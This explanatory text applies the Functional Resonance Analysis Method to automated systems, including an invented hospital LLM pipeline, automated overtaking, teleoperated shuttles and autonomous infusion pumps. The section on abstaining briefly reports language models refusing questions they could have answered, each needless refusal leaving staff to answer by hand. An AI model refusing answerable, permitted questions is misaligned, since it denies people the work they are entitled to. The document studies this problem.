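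Now suppose the analysts remove pharmacy staffing from their list, since it does not affect the lookup. The average then covers two conditions instead of three, and the scenario factor rises from 1.5 to 2.25. The index becomes 4.5 times the product of the scores, so a product of 6 is enough to exceed the threshold. The combinations that exceed it have a total probability of 6 per cent, which makes the coupling critical even though the laboratory system is no slower than before. Because the formula divides by the total number of conditions, including those with no impact, adding an irrelevant condition can make a critical coupling appear non-critical.

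Patriarca and colleagues tested six scenarios. The coupling for the radio instructions that a pilot needs before crossing a runway never exceeded the threshold in the mildest scenario. It exceeded it in 27.5 per cent of runs in the next four scenarios and in 77 per cent in the worst, which combined the least favourable rating for the controller's condition with an external disruption.

At least one of the published figures does not follow from the stated values. Notices that warn pilots of hazards act as a control on keeping the airport surface clear, and the paper reports that the index for this coupling exceeded 24 in 0.4 per cent of runs in two scenarios. With the worst scores, the index can reach only 4 × 4 × 1 × 0.5 × 1.75 = 14, so the calculation or some of the values must have differed from those in the text. The paper leaves validation with real data to later research.

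A more basic limit is that each index describes only one coupling. An output's score does not depend on what its function received from further upstream, and the result does not depend on whether two functions vary in the same run. The scenario factor can raise several indices together, but a critical path shows only where large variations might meet, not how likely they are to do so.

### The dispute over numbers

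Users of the method disagree about whether it should produce numbers. Slater and Hill (2025) report in *An "Intelligent" FMV, (FRAM Model Visualiser) for Estimating Probabilities of Outcomes* that human factors specialists consider numbers "not necessary and irrelevant", while engineers do not consider the method a serious approach without them.

One argument for quantifying the analysis is that it makes results easier to check. Hirose (2020) notes in his thesis, *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, that studies of safety at the level of functions are generally qualitative, which makes their validity difficult to confirm. He therefore builds simulations based on the method.

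Large models are also hard to analyse reliably, according to Patriarca and Simone (2024), who borrow from network theory in *Conceptualization of a functional random walker for the analysis of socio-technical systems* to account for the variability that passes through a system. The hospital's team could discuss all 22 couplings between its twelve functions in a meeting, but it could not do so with several hundred couplings.

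Numbers also make designs easier to compare. Bellini, Ceravolo and Nesi (2017) studied whether connected sensors and residents would help a city's transport system cope with a flash flood. They defined a variability rate, the amount of variation from an upstream function that a downstream function can absorb without its own output varying significantly more. Where data were missing, they derived the rate from expert judgements using fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. They found that the connected technology markedly improved the system's ability to cope, but this result depends on the expert judgements.

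Slater and Hill work with probabilities instead of scores. They calculate the probability that a function delivers its output by multiplying the probability that the required aspects are present by the probability that the function works given what it received. They tried this on a chain of four safety barriers. When they required every aspect to have at least a 90 per cent probability of being present, one barrier failed and the sequence stopped.

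The opposing view starts from the point that a FRAM model is neither a process model nor a graph or network model, as stated in slides from a meeting of the method's users, the FRAMily (2023). According to the FRAM glossary, analysts who want to calculate an outcome have to treat the functions as points and the couplings as fixed lines in a known order. This meets the practical demand for numbers but makes it difficult to consider other sequences. The glossary adds that the uncertainty in a function is "not simply probabilistic".

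Its alternative is an "emergent instantiation", which develops in cycles like those of the Visualiser's interpreter, updating each function's variability at every step. The order of events results from this procedure, so different conditions can change the order as well as the outcome.

Hollnagel gives a more practical reason in his 2018 guide. He describes the method as more qualitative than quantitative, mostly because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. The method could therefore use numbers if somebody finds a good way to obtain them.

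Scores from 1 to 4 only rank the ratings. A late output is not three times as variable as a punctual one, and if the experts had scored lateness as 5, some couplings would have changed places in the ranking. Rates, by contrast, count events. They are hard to collect for a conversation between a pilot and a controller but easier for much of an AI pipeline, because a hospital can log how often the kidney lookup exceeds ten seconds and send the same question to the model a hundred times. The objection about fixed sequences still applies to any calculation with these rates. Another problem is that a rate measured over a month mixes busy periods with quiet ones.

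### The invented hospital in plain probability

Suppose the hospital's analysts want to know how often an answer that should contain a kidney warning reaches the ward without one. They count each such answer as harm, although many would injure nobody. They estimate the frequency using ordinary probability, which is not part of functional resonance analysis.

Busy periods make up a quarter of the time and, for simplicity, a quarter of the questions. A draft omits the warning 2 per cent of the time when the model has both the guideline passage and the kidney result, and 50 per cent of the time when either is missing. All the rates are invented. The table shows the calculation for quiet periods, for busy periods, and for an analyst who knows only the averages for the month.

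| Step | Quiet | Busy | Averages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage missed | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| Kidney result late | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Both items present | 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2% | 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% | 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% |
| At least one missing | 8.8% | 40% | 17.2% |
| Warning omitted with both present | 0.912 × 0.02 = 1.824% | 0.60 × 0.02 = 1.2% | 0.828 × 0.02 = 1.656% |
| Warning omitted with one or both missing | 0.088 × 0.50 = 4.4% | 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% | 0.172 × 0.50 = 8.6% |
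| Warning omitted in total | 6.224% | 21.2% | 10.256% |
| Reviewer passes such a draft | 10% | 40% | 17.5% |
| Harm | 0.62% | 8.48% | 1.79% |

The overall rate of harm weights the quiet and busy results by how often each kind of period occurs:

0.75 × 0.62% + 0.25 × 8.48% = 2.59%

The analyst who has only the averages treats the functions as independent and estimates a rate of 1.79 per cent. Every average is correct, but for 10,000 such questions that rate gives 179 unwarned answers, when the real number was 259.

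The difference arises because a busy period makes all three functions worse at once. Within a quiet or busy period, the calculation treats them as independent, so a missed passage does not slow the laboratory system or distract the pharmacist. But drafts without the warning are more common when the pharmacist is most likely to pass them, and the averages don't reflect this overlap.

The analysts can work out the size of the overlap. Over the whole month, drafts omit the warning 9.97 per cent of the time (0.75 × 6.224 + 0.25 × 21.2). If omissions and lax reviews were spread independently over the month, harm would be 9.97 per cent of 17.5 per cent, or 1.74 per cent. The other 0.84 points come from this product:

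0.75 × 0.25 × (0.212 − 0.06224) × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.0084

The first bracket is the rise in omissions from quiet to busy periods, and the second is the rise in lax reviews. If either omissions or lax reviews were equally common all day, the product would be zero and using the averages would cause no error here.

Variations that coincide do not always increase the risk. The omission rate of 9.97 per cent is slightly lower than the 10.256 per cent calculated from the averages, because busy periods make the missed passage and the late result more likely to affect the same draft. In this example, one missing item puts the risk of omission at 50 per cent, and a second does not increase it.

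Between the hospital's quiet and busy periods, no single function's rate rises more than fivefold, but harm rises nearly fourteenfold. The analysts can check this by changing one rate at a time from its quiet value to its busy value. Harm rises from 0.62 per cent to 2.49 per cent if only the reviewer's rate changes, to 1.54 per cent if only the search rate changes, and to 1.35 per cent if only the lookup rate changes. Adding the three increases to the starting point gives 4.14 per cent, about half of the 8.48 per cent that occurs when all three change together. The difference arises entirely because the rates multiply, while every function stays within its ordinary range.

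A FRAM model can show the analysts that a missed passage weakens the review as well as the draft, because the pharmacist works from the same passages. Their calculation leaves this out by using one pass rate for all drafts in a period, so it probably underestimates harm even when it separates quiet from busy periods. To correct it, the analysts would need to know how often pharmacists pass a draft when a passage is missing, which they could not learn by testing the review function with complete sources.

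### Shared conditions and feedback

In the calculation, the share of busy time stays at a quarter whatever the pipeline does, because the ward's routine sets it. An answer without a warning does not make the evening any busier. With feedback, by contrast, a function's output changes the function that produced it, usually through other functions.

Hollnagel makes a similar distinction in his report for the Swedish regulator. Variation in a function can affect other functions directly through its output, as when a late result leaves less time for the next task. It can also change the common conditions by using up staff, adding goals or reducing the time available to everyone, which he calls second-order feedback. He considers the two effects together too complex to follow by hand. Hirose's simulation models include the interaction between functions and their working environment.

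The pharmacist's queries can create a feedback loop in the hospital. When she sends a doubtful draft back to the ward, the nurse asks again, and a new draft joins the queue. If she returns a share r of all drafts, including replacements, forty questions lead to 40 ÷ (1 − r) reviews. That is about 44 reviews when r is 10 per cent and about 57 when r is 30 per cent. The extra reviews leave less time for each draft.

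The effect of a longer queue depends on how she responds to it. If hurried reading made her doubt more drafts, r would rise and the queue would grow further, so the feedback would amplify itself. In the busy run she instead sent no queries. That kept the queue short, but it also removed the step that had brought in a fresh kidney result on the quiet afternoon. Feedback that steadies the workload can therefore let more errors through.

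*Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* explains that the Visualiser software does not let analysts connect a function's output directly to the same function, and marks the output as a loose end, so a loop has to pass through at least one other function. To show that slow reviews lengthen the pharmacist's own queue, the hospital's analysts would have to add a function such as "hold waiting drafts".

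A shared condition and feedback can look alike in a month's totals, because both produce long queues and hurried approvals on the same evenings. The order of events can help distinguish them. If demand before the drug round is responsible, the laboratory system and the queue slow down at about the same time, whatever the pharmacist has done. If her queries are responsible, the queue grows only after she has sent drafts back, and the laboratory system may still be running at its usual speed when the queue starts to grow.

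## Reducing and monitoring variability

In the fourth step, analysts decide which variation to reduce, which to keep and what to monitor. Hollnagel's 2018 guide omits the details because they go beyond the basics of the method, so published analyses are a better source. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* (McMillan, 2026) studies how staff at a British animal hospital give drugs by infusion. The written procedure had seven tasks, but a survey of 45 staff led to a model with more than 40 functions. McMillan recommended removing variation that helped nobody, such as incomplete labels and outdated versions of the dose calculator, and supporting variation that helped staff cope, for instance with a one-page calculator for emergencies.

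### Why some variation should stay

Ward staff at the animal hospital favoured thoroughness, while anaesthesia and emergency staff favoured speed so that sick animals got their drugs sooner. A rule requiring the full procedure every time would have made the work uniform but delayed urgent treatment. Staff would probably also have broken it, since they already skipped checks they had no time for.

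Managers at the invented hospital face a similar choice. A rule requiring the pharmacist to check every draft fully would fail because the pharmacist doesn't have time. If managers forbade queries to the ward, review times would vary less, but the quiet run would have ended with a dose based on an old kidney result.

Making every run of a model identical can also hide a problem. If a model recommends different doses when asked the same question, it may be guessing, and engineers can't see this when every run gives the same answer.

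### Sampling several drafts and voting

In voting, the software sends the same question to the model several times and keeps the most common answer. If a model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, at least two of three answers are wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time, but if it always errs on the same questions, the vote is still wrong 10 per cent of the time.

Actual results lie between these extremes. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared one answer with a vote over sixteen on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Voting raised accuracy from 70.1 to 80.9 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 90.1 to 93.4 per cent for one with 7 billion. This removed roughly a third of each model's errors but required about sixteen times as much generated text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes an earlier gain of 17.9 points on the same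 test to nearly independent errors. But if sixteen answers were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being right, the majority would almost never be wrong, so most of the larger model's errors must recur from one sample to the next.

Voting over a small number of answers can do harm. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), voting over three answers lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on one test and 2.5 on another while roughly tripling the cost. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared voting on every question with an ideal rule that always predicted correctly whether a vote would help. The ideal rule was 9 to 74 per cent more accurate in relative terms and used less than a third of the computing. No working system has such a rule, and the models were very small, but the gap shows that votes sometimes overturned a correct single answer.

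In the hospital's busy run, voting would make the error more likely, because every draft would start from the same prompt without the kidney result. In the earlier sampling example, one draft wrongly says "mildly" 66.5 per cent of the time at temperature 1, while at least two of three drafts would say it 74 per cent of the time.

### Abstaining when evidence is missing

A model can also decline to answer, which *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) considers appropriate when the document collection lacks the answer or the question is ambiguous. Abstaining dampens variability because it keeps guesses from reaching the reviewer.

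Models do not reliably abstain when they have insufficient evidence. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many instead made plausible claims that the evidence did not support. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained well, but the benchmark also found models refusing questions they could have answered. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals even though its search had found the answer. Each needless refusal leaves a question for someone to answer by hand. These studies measure how often models abstain correctly, not how much harm abstaining prevents.

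### Making an action wait for a check

Software can make the model wait until the evidence has arrived, instead of relying on the model's judgement. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) compares this rule, which is also the Visualiser's default, to a line of computer code. The hospital's software breaks the rule when it stops waiting for the kidney result after ten seconds. Enforcing the rule would take more time and would not catch a result that belonged to another patient.

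A person can judge more when checking, but a check by a person is easier to skip. Staff at the animal hospital were supposed to double-check each infusion, but said checks were partial, superficial or absent when they were busy, short-staffed or working out of hours. McMillan notes that a superficial check can give false reassurance, and proposes building an automatic check into the dose calculator and listing on the infusion sheet what a double-check must cover. The analysis took about 40 hours. The study did not test these proposals, so it does not show how many errors they would prevent.

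### Adding a second reviewer or model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the effect of adding a second model to a review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7 per cent of the 150 errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. These were the highest figures from several pairings of repeated runs, in which same-model pairs found 30.0 to 42.7 per cent and mixed pairs 44.7 to 56.7 per cent.

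The gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its being a different model, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better as a reviewer than Claude reviewing its own work. Someone also has to read all of GPT-5.4's findings, including the false alarms. About seven in ten findings matched no planted error, although some of these may have been real defects.

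Claude and GPT-5.4 tended to miss the same errors. Working alone, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, they would together have found about 96, but they found 85. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, more strongly among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge made mistakes on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other helped little.

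By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding. A low overlap does not establish that errors are independent. If two models each erred independently on 20 per cent of cases, both would err on 4 per cent and at least one would err on 36 per cent, an overlap of 11 per cent.

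Shared blind spots sharply reduce the benefit in the hospital. In busy periods the pharmacist passes 40 per cent of drafts that lack the kidney warning. A second, independent reviewer with the same rate would cut that to 16 per cent (0.40 × 0.40). Now suppose that 30 of those 40 points come from drafts that look complete to anyone who has not opened the kidney result, and that neither reviewer opens it. Both then pass all of these drafts. They pass one in seven of the rest (10 ÷ 70), and their slips on these are independent, so the share that gets past both is

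0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)² = 31.4%

The second reviewer removes less than a quarter of the missed cases instead of more than half. A second model that read the same draft and guideline passage would be limited in the same way, however capable it was. Giving it the kidney result would help more than using a model from a different developer.

### The invented hospital recomputed

Before any remedy, 2.59 per cent of the hospital's answers that needed a kidney warning reached the ward without one. The table shows the effect of two remedies on the same invented rates. In the first, the pharmacist's pass rate stays at 10 per cent all day, its level in quiet periods, perhaps because a colleague joins her before the drug round. In the second, the software drafts an answer only when it has both the guideline passage and the kidney result.

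| Arrangement | Harm, quiet | Harm, busy | Harm overall | Questions returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.62% | 8.48% | 2.59% | 0% |
| Reviewer stays at the quiet rate | 0.62% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 0% |
| No draft without both items | 0.18% | 0.48% | 0.26% | 16.6% |
| Both remedies | 0.18% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 16.6% |

Refusing to draft looks far better, but it returns 8.8 per cent of questions to staff in quiet periods and 40 per cent in busy ones. For each unwarned answer avoided, staff handle 20 returned questions in quiet periods but only 5 in busy ones. Refusal is therefore most useful when staff have the least time for the extra work. If the software refused only in busy periods, the harm rate would be 0.59 per cent and it would return 10 per cent of all questions to staff.

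The extra work can undo part of the gain. Suppose ten questions arrive in the twenty minutes before the drug round. Without the refusal, the pharmacist has two minutes for each draft. If four questions are refused and she answers them by hand at four minutes each, she has four minutes left for the other six drafts, or forty seconds each. The remaining drafts get less time than before whenever the returned questions take her more than two minutes each.

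This hurried review has a limited effect on total harm. Even if she passed every faulty draft in busy periods, harm from the drafts would be 0.44 per cent, because so few drafts would lack the warning. The returned questions are the greater risk, since a tired person answers them by hand and perhaps nobody checks the answer. If about 14 per cent of these questions got an answer without the warning, total harm would return to its original level (0.26% + 16.6% × 0.14 ≈ 2.6%). These figures exclude any harm from doses given late.

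The hospital could send returned questions to the nurse instead. When she asks again, a kidney result that was late will probably be there, but a missed passage will be missed again unless she rewords the question. The refusal should therefore identify the missing item.

### Watching for growing risk

A leading indicator is one that changes before harm occurs. In *Learn from what goes right*, Raben, Bogh and colleagues (2018) developed a way to derive leading indicators from a FRAM model and demonstrated it on the early detection of sepsis. The analysts look for functions that have variable output and are coupled to others, propose indicators for them, and check these against expert opinion and past adverse events.

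In *A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care*, Leon, Crowley and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to insulin treatment for people entering and leaving hospital. They modelled 59 functions and chose 21 as targets. Some of their indicators are for the people doing the work, such as a count of unfinished tasks on the patient's record. Others show the organisation how well its arrangements work, such as the share of patients with an up-to-date diabetes plan. Leon and colleagues have not yet tested whether any of these measures predicts harm.

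The invented hospital could use its pipeline's logs to measure how much outcomes and review times vary. For outcomes, staff could send a fixed set of questions through the software several times in the afternoon and again before the drug round, and count how often the dose changes. They should also watch for review times becoming more uniform, which may be a warning. If every review takes twenty seconds and no queries go to the ward, the pharmacist has stopped adjusting her effort to the draft.

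The share of kidney lookups that exceed the ten-second limit can rise for weeks before a patient is harmed. The hospital should record this share by time of day, since a monthly average hides delays during busy periods.

Queue length shows how much time the reviewer has for each draft. The useful count is the number of drafts waiting just before the drug round starts, plus any questions the software has returned. If returned questions weren't counted, a refusal rule would shorten the recorded queue while adding to the work.

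Of these measures, how often failures occur together is the closest to functional resonance. If missed passages (10 per cent) and late kidney results (8 per cent) were independent, both would affect 0.8 per cent of questions. In the invented hospital they coincide in 1.4 per cent, because both become more common in busy periods. The hospital can detect this in its logs even if no answer has done any harm, but it needs many questions to do so. Over 1,000 questions, or about 25 evenings, it would expect 14 coincidences instead of 8, and if the failures were independent, 14 or more would still occur by chance about one time in thirty.

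## Studies of automated driving and hospital care

The invented hospital can test its pipeline because the pipeline is already running. Researchers often apply FRAM to automation earlier, while designers can still change their plans, so they have no logs to analyze and no system to test repeatedly. The most detailed published studies, on road traffic and intensive care, therefore observed people at work but relied on expert opinion or reasoning to assess the automation.

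### Overtaking on a rural road

In *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*, Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021) set out to compare what a human driver and an automated car would each contribute to safety in a single manoeuvre. They reject an argument often made by supporters of automated driving, that removing the driver would prevent about 90 per cent of crashes because human error causes that share. Their objection is that drivers also prevent an unknown number of accidents.

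They chose overtaking on a straight, dry, two-lane rural road. In Germany, 58 per cent of fatal accidents in 2018 happened on rural roads, and overtaking causes most of the collisions with oncoming vehicles there. The overtaking car is stuck behind one travelling at 80 km/h where the limit is 100, with a third car behind them and traffic approaching from the other direction. It follows the slower car, swerves out, passes, merges and settles back into its lane. A person drives it in one version, and an automated system with no human standing by drives it in the other. People drive all the other cars in both.

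The team first modelled work-as-imagined. They took an existing breakdown of the driving task, based partly on the UK Highway Code, driving manuals and observation on the road, and turned its "if", "then" and "while" instructions into couplings. To find out what drivers really do, they put ten people in a driving simulator. Each person drove the scene three times in each of the four cars. On the second run, the drivers thought aloud. On the third, the simulation stopped at each of the five stages and the drivers explained what they would do in the next few seconds.

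Two researchers separately combined the written and the observed versions and then merged their results. Seven human-factors specialists reviewed the merged model. The planned workshop proved inefficient, so the reviewers split into three groups that each met for two and a half hours, and then all met for two more hours.

The finished model had 285 functions, 210 of them in the foreground, and 799 couplings, compared with 12 functions and 22 couplings in the invented hospital's model. The finished model was too large to follow by eye, so the researchers sorted its functions by car and by stage and calculated scores for them.

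Grabbe and colleagues used the same functions for the human and the automated driver and changed only the variability. This makes the two easy to compare, but it leaves out anything that only one of them does. They concede that new functions would appear once a person and an automated system shared the driving.

### Rating a driver and an automated car

To rate human variability, the researchers recorded thirty more people in the simulator and tracked their eye movements. They defined the ratings separately for each function. Lane keeping, for example, was precise if the car stayed on the centre line, acceptable if it stayed between the lane markings and imprecise if it crossed one. This worked for actions such as steering, but the team could learn little about perception and judgement, even with eye tracking. For most functions they instead interviewed another thirty people, who estimated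 how often in everyday driving they performed each task too early, on time, too late or not at all.

No public data existed on how automated cars performed these tasks, so the ratings came from twelve experts, most of them at German car makers and suppliers. Six experts rated each function by picking the one rating that seemed most probable, and the spread of their answers served as the measure of the automated car's variability.

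A driver's figure therefore estimates how often she is late, while the experts' figure partly reflects how much they disagree with one another. The calculation shows how much this difference can matter. It follows the scoring by Patriarca and colleagues described earlier, but with different values. Timing scores 1 for on time, 2 for too early, 4 for too late and 5 for not at all, and precision scores 1 for precise, 3 for acceptable and 5 for imprecise. *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* treats an output that is on time or precise as damping, an acceptable one as having no effect and a late one as amplifying, with the same factors as before (0.5, 1 and 2). Scores and factors are averages, weighted by how often each rating occurs.

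Suppose that a function's output is precise 20 per cent of the time and acceptable 80 per cent. Its average precision score is 2.6 and its average precision factor 0.9. If all six experts say that the output will be on time, the variability of the coupling is

1 × 2.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.17

If three experts say "on time" and three say "too late", the average timing score is 2.5 and the average timing factor 1.25, so the variability is

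2.5 × 2.6 × 1.25 × 0.9 = 7.3

The second result is six times the first, yet the car itself might always be on time, with three of the experts simply mistaken.

The drivers' own estimates probably err in the other direction. Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge that people have limited insight into how they drive, and a driver cannot count the times she looked up too late without realising it. Both weaknesses would make the human look steadier than the machine.

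The researchers then weighted each coupling by the positions of its two functions in the network. A function counted for more if it had many links, affected other road users or lay close to the rest of the model. The number of links had a weight of 4, and feedback loops had a weight of 1. The researchers chose these weights by their own judgement and say they still need testing against evidence.

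### Where the critical couplings lay

The automated car had higher total variability than human drivers. The largest gap was in the car-following stage, when the car has to judge whether to overtake. Passing was the most variable stage for both, and the automated car varied more there too. In the remaining stages, the automated car varied slightly less than human drivers.

The researchers ranked the functions by score and identified 23 risk functions for the human driver and 22 for the automated car. Ten appear on both lists, including assessing whether it is safe to overtake and merging back into the lane. The human driver's list consists mainly of actions and contains no perception tasks, whereas the automated car's list is mainly perception and judgement.

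Among the human driver's functions, keeping a distance from the car in front stood out. It receives little variation but passes on a lot, through twelve couplings, nine of which lead to the driver behind. If the distance keeps changing, that driver has to keep adjusting, but can also damp the variation by staying further back. One of the remaining couplings forms a loop with "increase speed", because speeding up changes the distance, which in turn influences the speed.

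For the automated car, the critical function is observing oncoming traffic. About 60 per cent of the variation it receives comes from judging whether there is room to complete the pass and whether another vehicle is hidden behind the first oncoming one. It runs at the same time as five other functions, such as checking the gap ahead of the slower car and assessing the road surface. Most of these are also highly variable, and they all feed the decision whether it is safe to overtake. FRAM analysts look for this kind of combination, in which several uncertain judgements reach one decision at the same moment. Every coupling from observing oncoming traffic leads to another function of the automated car, so no other driver can correct an error until the car begins to pull out.

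A task with little variability can still be risky. People are fairly consistent in judging whether they can overtake, but Grabbe and colleagues expect the rare mistakes to often end in an accident because so much depends on that judgment.

German accident research partly supports the model's account of human driving. In that research, 48 per cent of overtaking accidents happened in the passing stage, which the model rates as the most variable. The most common causes of fatal overtaking accidents on rural roads are overtaking despite oncoming traffic (42 per cent), overtaking when the situation is unclear (19 per cent) and mistakes in rejoining the lane (14 per cent). The model's risk functions cover the first and third causes but not the second. No comparable statistics existed for automated driving. Grabbe later formally tested the model's validity in his doctoral thesis, *The Contribution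 of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety* (2024).

### Why they favoured adaptive automation

Because the automated car varied more overall, Grabbe and colleagues advised against automating the whole manoeuvre. One alternative was to divide it by stage, with the person in charge while following and passing and the system in charge of the rest, but they preferred to divide it function by function. The person would do most of the perceiving and judging, decide whether to overtake and carry out the pass. The system would do most of the steering and speed control, follow the slower car, move into position and complete the manoeuvre. The two would share 12 per cent of the functions.

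The researchers then raised objections to their own scheme. A fixed division of work assumes that drivers will keep behaving as they did before, but drivers with better brakes tend to drive faster, and a person who leaves part of the work to a machine may lose track of the situation. Dividing the work too finely may also break up skills that a driver exercises as a whole, and information can get lost between person and machine. The researchers therefore favour adaptive automation, in which driver and machine share or exchange functions as the traffic or the driver's performance changes. They admit that drivers, who get little training, might find this confusing.

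The team's scores count against fully automating this manoeuvre, subject to the doubts about the experts' ratings, but they don't show that adaptive automation is better than a fixed division. The team never modelled an adaptive car, which would require adding functions for handing over control and rating the variability of each. The preference for adaptive automation comes from general research on how people work with machines.

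The experts rated a general concept of an automated car, based on what they expected of the technology in the short term. They made these ratings in 2021 or earlier. Grabbe's thesis later reported that Waymo was carrying passengers without a safety driver in limited areas of Phoenix and San Francisco. City streets pose different problems from overtaking on a rural road, but anyone assessing a current car would need new ratings.

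The researchers also suggested that safety tests could concentrate on the automated car's risk functions, since a car that failed those would need no further testing. Testing these functions first is sensible. But the researchers argued that testing could probably be limited to them, which is hard to reconcile with the method's principle of emergence.

### One operator, several driverless vehicles

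Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, but remote staff monitor the cars and can intervene. *The work organization in teleoperated driving* (Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler, 2024) uses FRAM to study how many vehicles one remote operator can look after. The operator can simply monitor a vehicle, give it advice, such as a path around an obstacle (remote assistance), or steer it at low speed (remote driving).

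They began with a reliability calculation. Suppose that a vehicle needs help every 20 minutes on average, that each problem takes 5 minutes to solve, and that the operator fails once every 60 minutes. If the journey depends on both of them, the average time between failures is

1 ÷ (1/20 + 1/60 + 5/(20 × 60)) ≈ 14 minutes

This is shorter than the vehicle's own 20 minutes because an operator who only reacts to breakdowns adds a second source of failure. To improve on those 20 minutes, the operator has to notice trouble in advance and prevent the stop.

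The calculation treats the vehicle and the operator as separate parts, so the researchers used FRAM to study how the two affect each other. They built a general model of teleoperated driving from 77 published sources and seven interviews. The interviewees had more experience designing such systems than operating them. In the model, safety, punctuality and smooth traffic all depend on the same four functions: the vehicle's driving, its emergency stop, the operator's work and the behaviour of other road users. The researchers did not rate variability in this model and looked only at how many links each function had.

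The researchers simulated a smaller model with seven foreground and four background functions. It follows shuttles on a 20-kilometre route that takes an hour without interruptions. They varied the number of shuttles per operator, how often each shuttle needed help, and whether a dispatcher shared the work by monitoring the shuttles and passing requests to the operator. They simulated 16 of the 18 resulting combinations, 1,000 times each. Only three were manageable, meaning that workload stayed between 30 and 70 per cent for the whole hour. The table gives the total number of interventions needed per hour and the result in each case.

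| Help needed per shuttle | 1 shuttle | 5 shuttles | 10 shuttles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (3 times an hour) | 3: too little work | 15: manageable for an operator alone | 30: manageable with a dispatcher |
| Medium (6 times an hour) | 6: too little work | 30: manageable with a dispatcher | 60: not manageable |
| High (9 times an hour) | 9: too little work | 45: not manageable | 90: not simulated |

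Five shuttles that each need help six times an hour and ten that each need it three times an hour are both manageable combinations, and both require 30 interventions an hour. The simulation supports a workload of about 15 interventions an hour for one person or 30 for two, rather than a particular number of vehicles.

Performance declined even with these combinations. Thirty interventions an hour include twenty cases of remote assistance and five of remote driving. At the fastest times the researchers assumed, two and three minutes, these take 55 minutes if the operator handles them one after another, so a queue forms whenever a few requests coincide. All performance measures were good during the first hour, but by the time the last shuttle arrived, punctuality, passenger satisfaction and safety had fallen to a level the researchers rated critical. Workload left the acceptable range in some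 runs, although the average stayed within it.

The results depend heavily on how often vehicles need help, and the researchers took these rates from the seven interviews. Their lowest rate amounts to one intervention every 6.7 kilometres. They also cite a Waymo figure of one takeover every 17,847 kilometres, about 2,700 times rarer. The two figures may not count the same events, but at Waymo's rate, ten shuttles travelling at 20 km/h would need help about once every 89 hours, and the operator would have almost nothing to do.

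The finding that one shuttle per operator is too dull follows almost directly from another assumption, that workload starts at 50 per cent and falls by 2 points for every idle minute. Workload therefore leaves the acceptable range after ten idle minutes. Participants in a simulator experiment by Andersson and colleagues also described such work as boring, which gives the finding some independent support.

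The simulation omitted much of what FRAM was designed to study. The radio link never lagged, and requests were served in a fixed order by vehicle number. Operators were sometimes slow, but even when hurried they never made a mistake such as sending a shuttle down the wrong path, so their output could vary in timing but not in precision. The equivalent in the invented hospital would be a pharmacist who kept people waiting on a busy evening but never missed an error.

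Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler recommend remote assistance over remote driving, clear rules for prioritising requests, standby operators for busy periods, and a temporary switch to one operator per vehicle in emergencies. They describe their model as work-as-imagined because they observed no operators. Like the overtaking study, their study analysed a planned system.

### Infusion pumps in intensive care

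An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. An autonomous pump would choose the rate itself, for example to control blood sugar with insulin. A British project examined how a hospital could assure the safety of such a pump. The Health Research Authority's *Safety assurance of autonomous IV medication management systems (SAM)* lists Human Reliability Associates as the sponsor and gives the project's length as just under eighteen months. The project included 26 interviews, concentrated on one intensive care unit and used scenarios at three levels of autonomy. The researchers modelled real infusion work, although the autonomous pump was still only planned.

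The project's guidance explains why testing the pump alone would not be enough. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers of medical AI usually define their product narrowly, for example as a breast-screening algorithm that takes in mammograms and outputs a likelihood of cancer. The algorithm's measured performance then tends to drop when a hospital uses it for patients from another population or health system. A narrow test of the pump would show whether it keeps blood sugar under control. With FRAM, analysts also consider how the pump communicates with nurses, doctors and the electronic patient record.

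The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* lists among its publications a FRAM analysis of present-day infusions by Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020). According to IVTEAM's summary, *Applying functional resonance analysis method FRAM to intravenous infusion practices*, people from nursing, medicine, pharmacy, safety, IT and human factors worked on the model together to study how staff cope when rules conflict, goals clash or demand exceeds capacity. They found that staff sometimes gave a drug before anyone had prescribed it, and that double checks ranged from thorough to slight. They did not classify this variation as good or bad, because they considered it unavoidable wherever the contradictions had no easy solution.

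Functional resonance analysis can reveal problems with incomplete prescriptions that a developer would miss by testing an autonomous pump only with complete ones. Official guidance requires written prescriptions to be complete, but they rarely are. What is missing depends on the drug, the experience of the doctor and the nurse, and the time available. A nurse who knows the drug and the unit's habits can often fill the gap, so an analyst would rate the prescription as acceptable. An autonomous pump may be unable to fill it, and the analyst would then rate the same prescription as imprecise.

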